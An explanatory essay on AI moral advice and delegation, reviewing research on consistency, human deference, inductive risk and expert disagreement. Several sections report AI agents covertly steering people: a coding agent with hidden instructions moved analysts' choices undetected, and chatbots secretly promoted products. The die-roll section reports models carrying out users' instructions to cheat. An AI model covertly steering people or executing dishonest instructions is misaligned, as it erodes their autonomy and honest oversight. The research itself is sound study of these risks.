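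The psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues published a more demanding comparison in 2025. In their first study, 501 people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements against explanations by ordinary people. The Decoder reported that the raters found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. The second study compared advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. The 900 raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. According to Scientific American, Dillion and colleagues concluded that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

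The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such results with some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult. A rater who calls advice "correct" is mostly reporting agreement with it. If most raters feared cancer more than needless biopsies, they would give high marks to an AI that recommended screening at 40, while raters more worried about biopsies might prefer one that recommended 50. Good prose can also raise ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that raters were responding to the style of GPT-4's answers. Some of Appiah's disadvantage may also come from writing for a newspaper column, which is partly meant to interest readers.

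Still, the ratings suggest that GPT-4o could raise considerations that people recognised as relevant. An adviser who does that can be useful even to someone who rejects the adviser's conclusion.

### Consistency when the wording changes

Researchers can check whether an adviser is consistent without agreeing on the right answer. Suppose the screening panel has to choose between starting at age 40 and starting at age 50. It asks an AI in separate conversations whether screening should start at 40 and whether it should start at 50, and the AI answers no both times. One of these answers must be wrong, whatever anyone thinks about false alarms. If the panel followed the AI's advice, it would choose 50 after the first question and 40 after the second.

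Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder ran four studies of bias in language models' moral decisions, published first as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024) and then in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule (Dolan, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, 2025).

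Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. It also affected how altruistic the models were. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that they hated but that helped many people.

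The second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday situations from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Asking about doing something versus not doing it produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between people's "yes" and "no" answers. For the models, the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

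The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text did not show the biases, but the version fine-tuned (trained further) as a chatbot showed them strongly. Developers often fine-tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and Maier argued that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases. This is also a reason for caution about Dillion's result, because someone who reads one well-written answer cannot see whether the model would give the opposite advice if the question were reworded.

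Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

### Which findings still hold in 2026?

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for omission bias with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and the model has to say what the driver should do. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver tells them to. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that says the driver shouldn't speak up in either version has recommended doing nothing both times, even though the deer lives in the first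 and dies in the second.

The models gave this double no in 6% to 55% of pairs, with GPT-4o at 6%, Grok 4.3 at 12%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18% and GLM-4.6 at 25%. In the three model families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. Among the Llama models, the rate was 49% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger. But a low rate doesn't guarantee consistency. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a double no in only 6% of pairs but a double yes in 23%, so it often recommended intervening whichever way things were going.

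These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues had an AI answer each dilemma from five moral perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only the dilemmas where at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Across the eight models in the main test, the double no averaged 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample from the full set. The models chose to do nothing more often where moral theories conflict, which is also where the screening panel would most want help.

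But answering no both times isn't always a mistake, because someone might think that the deer's fate is the friend's business, or that causing a death is worse than allowing one. The test shows that a model's advice depends on what will happen by default, and people disagree about how much that should matter.

Prompting had mixed results. When Lee and colleagues asked the eight models to think step by step, the average rate of double no fell from 30% to 14%, but the rate of double yes rose from 6% to 14%. When they asked the models to argue against their own first answer, as people are often advised to do, the rate of double no rose to 40%.

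Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, re-examined the effect of yes/no wording in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using about 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas. A model's "no" rejects a proposal, but the word itself and its position among the options may also influence the answer. Huang separated these influences by asking whether the model approved or opposed, changing which option came first, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Each effect has a score from -1 to +1, with the largest possible effect at either extreme.

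With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored -0.91 on the usual yes/no test. Almost all of this came from a pull towards the word "no" and towards whichever option came last, and very little from a tendency to reject proposals. The pull was much weaker when the model reasoned before answering. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly neutral on the same test without reasoning, at -0.08, but it had a pull of +0.42 towards approving, whatever label stood for approval. Every configuration that Huang tested showed at least one such effect, and some models leaned towards "yes". The broad finding that wording shifts models' answers therefore still holds, but the claim that models in general lean towards "no" does not.

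Huang also avoided most of the problem by letting the models answer in their own words and having a second model classify each answer. Two judge models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The answering models' decisions also matched their ratings of the same options fairly closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. Chatbots usually respond to requests for advice in paragraphs, so the yes/no effects may matter more for automated checks that accept only a one-word verdict. But Huang never changed the stories themselves, so free-text answers might still depend on the default, which Lee and colleagues did change.

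Neither 2026 test included a new group of human participants, so the tests don't show whether current models are less consistent than people. They also can't show whether a model's next version will give the same advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian (more focused on total benefit) from one version to the next.

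### Do people trust the advice, and do they follow it?

Bigman and Gray reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) suggests one possible reason, which is that people hesitate to entrust moral decisions to an AI they think cannot fully think and feel. Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people rated human moral advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers even when both gave the same advice.

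This distrust comes partly from knowing that the advice is from AI. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) likewise finds that trust depends on both how good the advice is and whether people learn its source.

People may also follow advice from a source they trust less. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, some of it selfish and some altruistic, but half the participants read that a philosopher had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, at about 58 out of 100 compared with 51. Yet selfish advice made people's answers roughly 13 points more selfish on a 100-point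 scale than altruistic advice did, and the supposed author made no significant difference.

In a second study, 490 people tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which Landes and colleagues had instructed to give useless advice to half of them. For example, it told one user who asked about lazy teammates that the group should hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated this version about 71 points worse than the good one. When both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, it influenced both groups equally.

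In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a recommendation with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. This makes it less likely that people in the earlier studies were judging each piece of advice on its merits, which could be seen as healthy. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to any answer that seems good enough, the kind of moral deference that worries philosophers such as Hills.

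Whether people accept AI advice is also a separate question from whether they find AI judges fair, because a defendant cannot ignore a judge's decision the way the laptop's owner can ignore ChatGPT's advice.

### Do people behave worse when a machine acts for them?

Delegation can also change how the person delegating behaves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a die-roll task long used to measure cheating. Participants saw the result of each roll in private and earned as many cents as the number they reported, from one to six, so they could earn more by lying. Each participant reported ten rolls, either personally or through a machine.

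In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to one of four conditions. In the second, 801 people took part, and those in the three machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were close to those in the first study.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
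| The participant | Report each result | About 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | State which number to report for each of the six possible results | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Choose one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes dishonest, or always reporting a six | About 50% |
| A machine that pursued a goal | Set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | About 15% |

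Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out the lie. Someone writing a rule has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, but turning a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since moving a dial slightly is a less definite act than misreporting a roll. However, the main result held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers instead. The stakes were only a few cents, so the exact percentages may not carry over to decisions with higher stakes.

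In the third study, people gave written instructions, as they would to a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from other people. When the instructions called for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, although refusing could cost them money.

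A fourth study replaced the die roll with a tax declaration. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. This time, people also asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents, intending them to declare an average of 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

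Among the warnings Köbis and colleagues tried, an explicit ban on the specific kind of misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Such a ban is hard to use widely because somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the honesty rates in the table measure how people chose to instruct a machine, so a better-behaved model would not by itself make people more honest.

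After trying the task both ways, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves in future. Even most of those who had cheated said this.

### From experimental results to who should decide

Experiments can give a health body good grounds for refusing to let an AI decide. If the AI recommends a different screening age when someone rewords the question, the body can recognise the problem without a moral theory. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence for letting the AI decide, because an AI could be perfectly consistent by answering "50" to every version of the question or by always putting cost before lives.

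Researchers need a standard of good judgement to show that a consistent AI also judges well. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) uses MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, to illustrate why this is difficult. A professional ethicist trained the program by judging cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment, and rating how strongly each possible response satisfied or violated four duties, including justice and respect for autonomy. The program then derived a rule that reproduced the ethicist's judgements. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A high score for such a program would show only that its judgements matched its trainer's.

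Evidence about whether people accept AI's moral judgements has a similar limit, because people can be wrong about which adviser is reliable. Following an AI's advice also does not authorise it to make rules for everyone else. Public distrust may still make an AI-written guideline hard to introduce, and a democratic government should take that distrust seriously.

The die-roll results are more useful for deciding how to delegate. Greene worried that open-ended instructions leave assumptions unstated. These results suggest that people may also use vague goals to ask for things they would be reluctant to spell out. If the health body has to write down how many false alarms it will accept to prevent one death, the panel's members must state the trade-off themselves, and the public can challenge it.

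## Can the factual work be separated from the value judgements?

A panel that has written down how many false alarms it will accept might hope to leave everything else to the AI. Under a popular rule, machines should answer questions of fact and people should answer questions of value. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) draws this line between "fact-based" and "judgment-based" decisions in *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*. He expects anyone would choose an AI to diagnose cancer from a test result if it were demonstrably better than a person. But he thinks people should decide the proper immigration policy, or whether one person's right to play music outweighs a neighbour's right to quiet. Once people have worked out the rules, machines could perhaps apply them and send the hard cases back.

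A reader of *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) on Schneier's blog suggested that society might find deaths caused by self-driving cars less acceptable than those caused by human drivers, even if evidence showed that the cars kill fewer people. Schneier's rule works in this case because the number of deaths is a fact and their acceptability is a value judgement. The rule is harder to apply when values affect what counts as an accurate answer.

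Whether a particular woman has cancer is a question of fact, but which of two AI tools reads mammograms better is partly a question of value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two tools each read the mammograms of the same 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer. Tool A finds nine of the cancers and raises 90 false alarms. Tool B finds eight and raises 30. Tool B makes fewer mistakes in total, 32 against 91, but Tool A finds one more cancer and raises 60 more false alarms. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer Tool A.

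### Inductive risk

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, not only when they advise on policy afterwards.

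Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. This also avoids a problem for Rudner. One finding can inform many decisions, and no single standard of evidence suits them all. The same batch of vaccine, for example, might go to children or to animals.

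Jeffrey's proposal is attractive for AI because software can attach a probability to each of a million mammograms, and each clinic can then choose its own cut-off. Rudner had anticipated the proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has also accepted a claim, that the evidence supports 0.3. Jeffrey could answer that people can be 30% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. That seems right about private belief, but somebody has to decide that the analysis behind a published figure is good enough to publish.

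Heather Douglas answered Jeffrey more concretely in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which examines research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones contained tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out. The researchers therefore had to decide which error to risk before they had any probability to report. In principle they could have given a probability for each slide, but they would still have had to choose which rats to study and which statistical model to fit.

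In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help determine how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. By this standard, a panel member who fears missed cancers may accept weaker proof that screening at 40 saves lives, but may not add deaths to the table to strengthen the case. An AI's draft should meet the same standard, but this is harder to enforce because a reader who sees only "screening at 40 saves lives" can't tell whether the AI accepted modest evidence or overstated it.

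### Deriving the threshold

A simple calculation shows where the value judgement enters. Suppose the health body's AI drafts leaflets about medicines and has to decide whether to warn readers of a possible side effect. Let *p* be the probability that the medicine causes this side effect. Let *M* be the loss from failing to warn of a real side effect, and *F* the loss from a false alarm, which might frighten people away from a useful medicine. Assume that correct decisions carry no loss.

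If the leaflet includes the warning, it is wrong only when there is no harm, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it leaves the warning out, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Warning is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *p* × (*F* + *M*) > *F*, and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Now suppose that the evidence puts the probability of harm at 0.3.

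| How bad is a missed harm? | Threshold for warning | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of not warning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times as bad as a false alarm (*M* = 9*F*) | 0.1 | 0.7*F* | 2.7*F* | Warn |
| Equally bad (*M* = *F*) | 0.5 | 0.7*F* | 0.3*F* | Don't warn |

Two editors could agree on every fact about a medicine and still disagree about whether its leaflet should include a warning, because they differ on how strong the evidence of harm must be. Setting that threshold is a value judgement, and an AI told only to "warn readers when there is good evidence of harm" has to make it.

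The formula also works backwards. A threshold *t* implies that a missed harm is (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm, so warning at 0.2 implies that a missed harm is four times as bad. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, although it can look neutral because it means warning when harm is more likely than not. Few people would accept that weighting for cancer. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is 60 times as bad as a false alarm should call a woman back whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 61, or about 1.6%.

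The formula simplifies real decisions. For example, some readers will ignore a warning. If the warning prevents only half of the harm, the threshold in the first row of the table rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. The AI could study how many readers will ignore the warning, because that is a factual question. The formula also puts fear and injury on a single scale, which some people would reject. The formula still gives the health body a way to divide the work. The AI can estimate *p*, the body can check whether harms that the AI rates at 0.3 turn out to be real about 30% of the time, and people can choose *M* and *F*.

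### How values enter a draft

Much AI-assisted content contains no probability that a person could compare with a threshold. The AI writes sentences, and it repeatedly chooses which sources to draw on, what to leave out, what to put first and which words to use.

The first step, selecting sources, already involves a value judgement. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (Ai2, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 scientists, describes a researcher who uses AI to review the literature and then has to check whether it overlooked conflicting evidence. An AI that stops searching early may miss a trial that found no benefit from screening, while one that searches for longer costs more and brings in weaker studies. Deciding when to stop is therefore a question of inductive risk, even though the search looks like clerical work.

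Summaries then drop most of the detail. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. Many of the summaries made broader claims than the originals. For instance, a summary might turn "the treatment helped the patients in this trial" into "the treatment helps patients". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models for accuracy tended to make the problem worse.

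Peters and Chin-Yee tested models that are now out of date, so their percentages may not apply to current ones, although the newer models in their study tended to do worse than the older ones. Some of these overgeneralisations are mistakes that an editor can catch by reading the original. But every summary has to leave out some qualifications, and which ones are safe to omit depends on what would happen if a reader were misled. For example, a journalist may be able to leave out that most of the women in a trial were over 50, but a panel considering women of 40 needs to know it.

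Developers therefore can't fix the problem simply by removing bias, because a summary has to emphasise something. Schneier seems to recognise this when he says, as quoted by the podcast Keen On America, that "a value is just a bias we like". In his terms, the health body is asking for a bias it likes if it wants a summary that emphasises harms to younger women.

Order and wording also influence readers. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. An AI's draft that begins with "start at 45" may have a similar effect on the panel, even if the rest discusses 40 and 50 fairly.

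Writing assistants can change what their users think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, and some had one that suggested text against it. The slant of the suggestions affected both the posts and the views people reported in a survey afterwards. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift on other political questions, in experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce its effect.

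### The Anthropic trial

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts resist this kind of influence within their own field. Their 50 participants, all professionals trained in working out cause and effect from data, each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for its members, and its board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity. To estimate the gain, the analysts had to make four choices, each of which could move the result by several percentage points.

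| Choice | Options | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or per dollar of operating costs | Whether land or money matters more to the members |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels with statistical adjustments | Which assumptions about the farms are more believable |
| Farms covered | Farms that enrolled, or the whole membership | Whom the service is meant to benefit |
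| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count large producers more | Whether a small farm's gain matters as much as a large one's |

An analyst who gives large producers more weight in the estimate is making a value judgement about whose gains count. Under Schneier's rule, the whole task might still pass for factual work, because the board is asking for a number.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

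The 86% includes cases where an analyst would have chosen the same option anyway. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated that the agent's support raised an option's chance of being chosen by 72 percentage points. If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent favoured, and the coin flip matched their choice in about half of those cases.

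The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, but it suggests that an agent can substantially influence a decision without arguing about the decision itself.

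Few analysts seem to have noticed. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. People often adopt a colleague's good argument without citing the colleague, and the agent's arguments were honest. However, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and KIberblick reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives for 39% of the choices.

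The effect may be smaller in ordinary work, because the agent was told to take sides, the data were synthetic, and the analysts were new to farming. But an agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. When the researchers ran one, it made the same five choices, including the final recommendation, in 91% of runs. A shared default would push all analysts the same way, whereas a coin flip would at least push them in different directions.

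Refusing to use the agent would also have a drawback. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The comparison was not randomised, because the 11 analysts who worked without AI chose to. But if it is even roughly right, the agent made the calculations more reliable while taking over choices that depended partly on values.

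### How far the steering evidence goes

Earlier experiments also found that people can miss an AI's influence. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot covertly promoted one of two books, and 36% of participants changed their choice. The steering worked even on people who correctly guessed which book it was promoting. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), conversations with manipulative agents raised people's ratings of harmful options, yet people rated those agents about the same as the other agents.

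Other evidence points to limits on AI's influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly tried to push users' views on a universal basic income in an assigned direction, sometimes raising the subject itself. Eight weeks of this had little effect on their views. The result may differ from the farming trial's because the users already had opinions about basic income and did not need to decide anything. The analysts in the farming trial needed an answer within the hour, and for 77% of the choices the agent stated its preference before they did.

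Giving an AI agent an opinion doesn't always bias its results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) used data from a project in which many teams of researchers had studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When the instructions for two AI coding agents included an anti-immigration belief, the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates barely moved. An earlier reanalysis had found that the human researchers' own beliefs on the subject were a major reason their estimates differed. Replacing an AI with a person would therefore not keep values out of factual work.

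### Keeping the choices visible

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite the farming trial as a reason to doubt that formal human approval guarantees a human decision. They suggest giving the people who approve important decisions some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. This would help to find reviewers who miss errors, but it would not detect what happened in the trial, because both options were defensible. The health body therefore also needs ways to expose choices between defensible options.

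One remedy is to show several framings. The draft guideline could state the fall in deaths both per 1,000 women and as a percentage, and give the best argument for each starting age. This is easy when there are two standard ways to present a number. It is harder for a topic like immigration, which an AI could frame in dozens of ways, because it would have to choose which framings to show and which to put first. Herdağdelen and colleagues recommend presenting both sides, but the farming trial did not test whether this would have made the analysts more independent. It still seems more promising than a general warning about bias, since warnings failed with the writing assistants.

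Publishing thresholds is better suited to repeated decisions. If the health body publishes a rule that its leaflets warn of any side effect with a probability above 0.1, readers can work out that it treats a missed harm as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and they can object. Douglas's point still applies, because a published threshold does not reveal the choices that produced the probability. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) recommends having the AI state these choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner would also want to know how its conclusions might change under the alternatives.

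AI makes this kind of checking much easier. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses of the farming data, and an agent could run them all, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. If every one showed a gain above 4%, the board could expand the service without settling what it meant by productivity. If only half did, the board would know that its decision depended on those choices and could make them itself. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to list the choices and options first, and may miss some.

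The most direct remedy is for each panel member to set the weights, by writing down an acceptable number of false alarms, before seeing the AI's draft. But having a prior opinion only partly protects against the AI's influence. Analysts in the farming trial who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. A written number might be harder to abandon than a passing remark to a coding agent, but the trial doesn't show that.

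People may also struggle to put their values into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. About half conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did better with written instructions, and the rest did equally well with both. Choices about money may not be a good guide to decisions about cancer, but the panel could still try both methods. Members could first choose between pairs of imaginary screening programmes, then check whether the weights the AI infers match their stated values.

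The members should check the AI's reasons as well as its answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment on trust in which some AI advisers were designed to reach the decision a person's values favoured, but for reasons that did not match those values. An adviser like that could recommend 45 to the screening panel because it saves money, when the members favour 45 because it spares women needless biopsies. The members would discover the difference only when a cheaper test with more false alarms became available.

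Weights set in advance should be open to change, because people often learn what they care about by seeing the consequences. A member who would accept 400 false alarms in the abstract may reconsider after reading what a biopsy involves. If members record their original number, their revised number and the reason for the change, the panel can at least ask whether they were persuaded by new evidence or by how the AI presented it. If they write their numbers down separately, they will find out whether a split between 40 and 50 is about the evidence or about false alarms before anyone tries to settle it.

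## Who should settle a disagreement between experts?

Suppose the panel's members have written down their numbers separately, and one expert still favours 40 while another favours 50. Who should settle the disagreement depends on its cause. If one of them has misread a table, an AI may be the best available judge. If they disagree about how much a false alarm matters, reading the table more carefully won't settle it.

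### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree for at least five reasons, and one dispute often involves several of them.

| Cause | Example on the screening panel | How to check for it | What an AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | One expert has read "per 10,000 women" as "per 1,000" | Ask both to go back to the source | Find the error and show where it is |
| Different evidence | One expert has read a newer trial | Give both the same papers and ask again | Find what each has missed |
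| Different definitions | One counts every needless recall as a false alarm, the other only those that lead to a biopsy | Ask both to classify the same ten cases | Notice the two meanings and recalculate under each |
| Different thresholds | Both think it 70% likely that screening at 40 saves lives, but one wants 90% before acting | Ask what probability would change their minds | Work out what each threshold implies |
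| Different values | Both accept the figures for deaths and false alarms, but only one thinks the exchange worthwhile | Ask them to suppose that the figures are certain | Describe the consequences of each choice |

A careless mistake, an unread paper or an ambiguous word can look like a clash of values, so it makes sense to check for these first. If two experts mean the same thing by "false alarm", have read the same trials and still disagree when they assume the numbers are certain, their disagreement is probably about values. An AI could do much of this checking by questioning each expert separately and comparing the answers. The experts should confirm its conclusions, though, because people can also disagree about whether someone has made a mistake or is using a different definition.

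A threshold implies a view about how bad each kind of error is, as the formula for the medicine leaflets showed, but the person applying it may not hold that view. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied two London screening centres. At one, a further pair of readers reviewed only the mammograms on which the first two readers disagreed. At the other, a pair reviewed every mammogram that either reader wanted to follow up. Before this review, one or both readers had flagged 6.4% of the women without cancer at the first centre and 11.2% at the second. The review almost eliminated the difference. Readers at the second centre could flag more women because colleagues would check every flag, so their higher rate does not show that they minded false alarms less.

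Values can also be hidden in a dispute about evidence. An expert who dislikes false alarms may look harder for faults in the trials that favour starting at 40. One test is to show both experts each trial's methods without its results and ask whether the trial is good enough to count. An AI could easily remove the results from fifty trial reports, a task that would be tedious for a person.

### Why a split panel has no neutral summary

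A panel may know exactly why its members disagree and still be unable to say what it thinks as a group. Suppose three experts consider three statements. P is that starting at 40 cuts deaths. Q is that a cut of the expected size would outweigh the false alarms. R is that the health body should recommend starting at 40. Everyone agrees that it should do so only if P and Q are both true.

| | P: it cuts deaths | Q: the benefit would outweigh the false alarms | R: recommend it |
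|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's views are consistent. Expert 3, for example, doubts that screening at 40 saves lives but thinks that saving lives would be worth the false alarms. Yet if the panel votes on each statement separately, it will conclude that screening at 40 saves lives, that this benefit is worth the false alarms, and that nobody should recommend the screening.

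List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Scholars of law and economics first drew attention to it in courts with several judges, but Mongin (2018) points out in *Judgment Aggregation* that it applies equally to a political assembly or an expert committee. With the same expert opinions, the panel rejects screening at 40 by two votes to one if it votes on the conclusion, but recommends it if it votes on the two premises and accepts whatever follows from them.

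Suppose the health body asks an AI to summarise the panel's view in a sentence. The AI could accurately write "One majority believes that screening at 40 saves lives, and another believes that the benefit would outweigh the false alarms" or "Most members oppose screening at 40." Only the first would lead readers to expect a recommendation to screen. The AI could avoid choosing by giving the whole table of votes, and often it should, but the clinics couldn't tell from the table whom to invite.

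A cleverer voting rule won't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements while meeting three conditions: it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every member the same weight, and treats every statement alike. The votes in the table are enough to show why this is so for three experts:

1. P has two supporters, Q has two, and the denial of R has two.
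2. A rule that treats members and statements alike must therefore adopt all three of these or none of them.
3. If it adopts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together require R.
4. If it adopts none, it has to deny P, deny Q and accept R, which is also a contradiction.

Relaxing the conditions a little doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that drops the requirement to weight every member equally. It requires only that the group's judgement on each statement depend solely on what the members think of that statement, and that the group adopt anything they all accept. For sets of statements like the panel's, the only rules that meet these conditions and always give consistent and complete results are dictatorships, in which one member's opinions become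 the group's.

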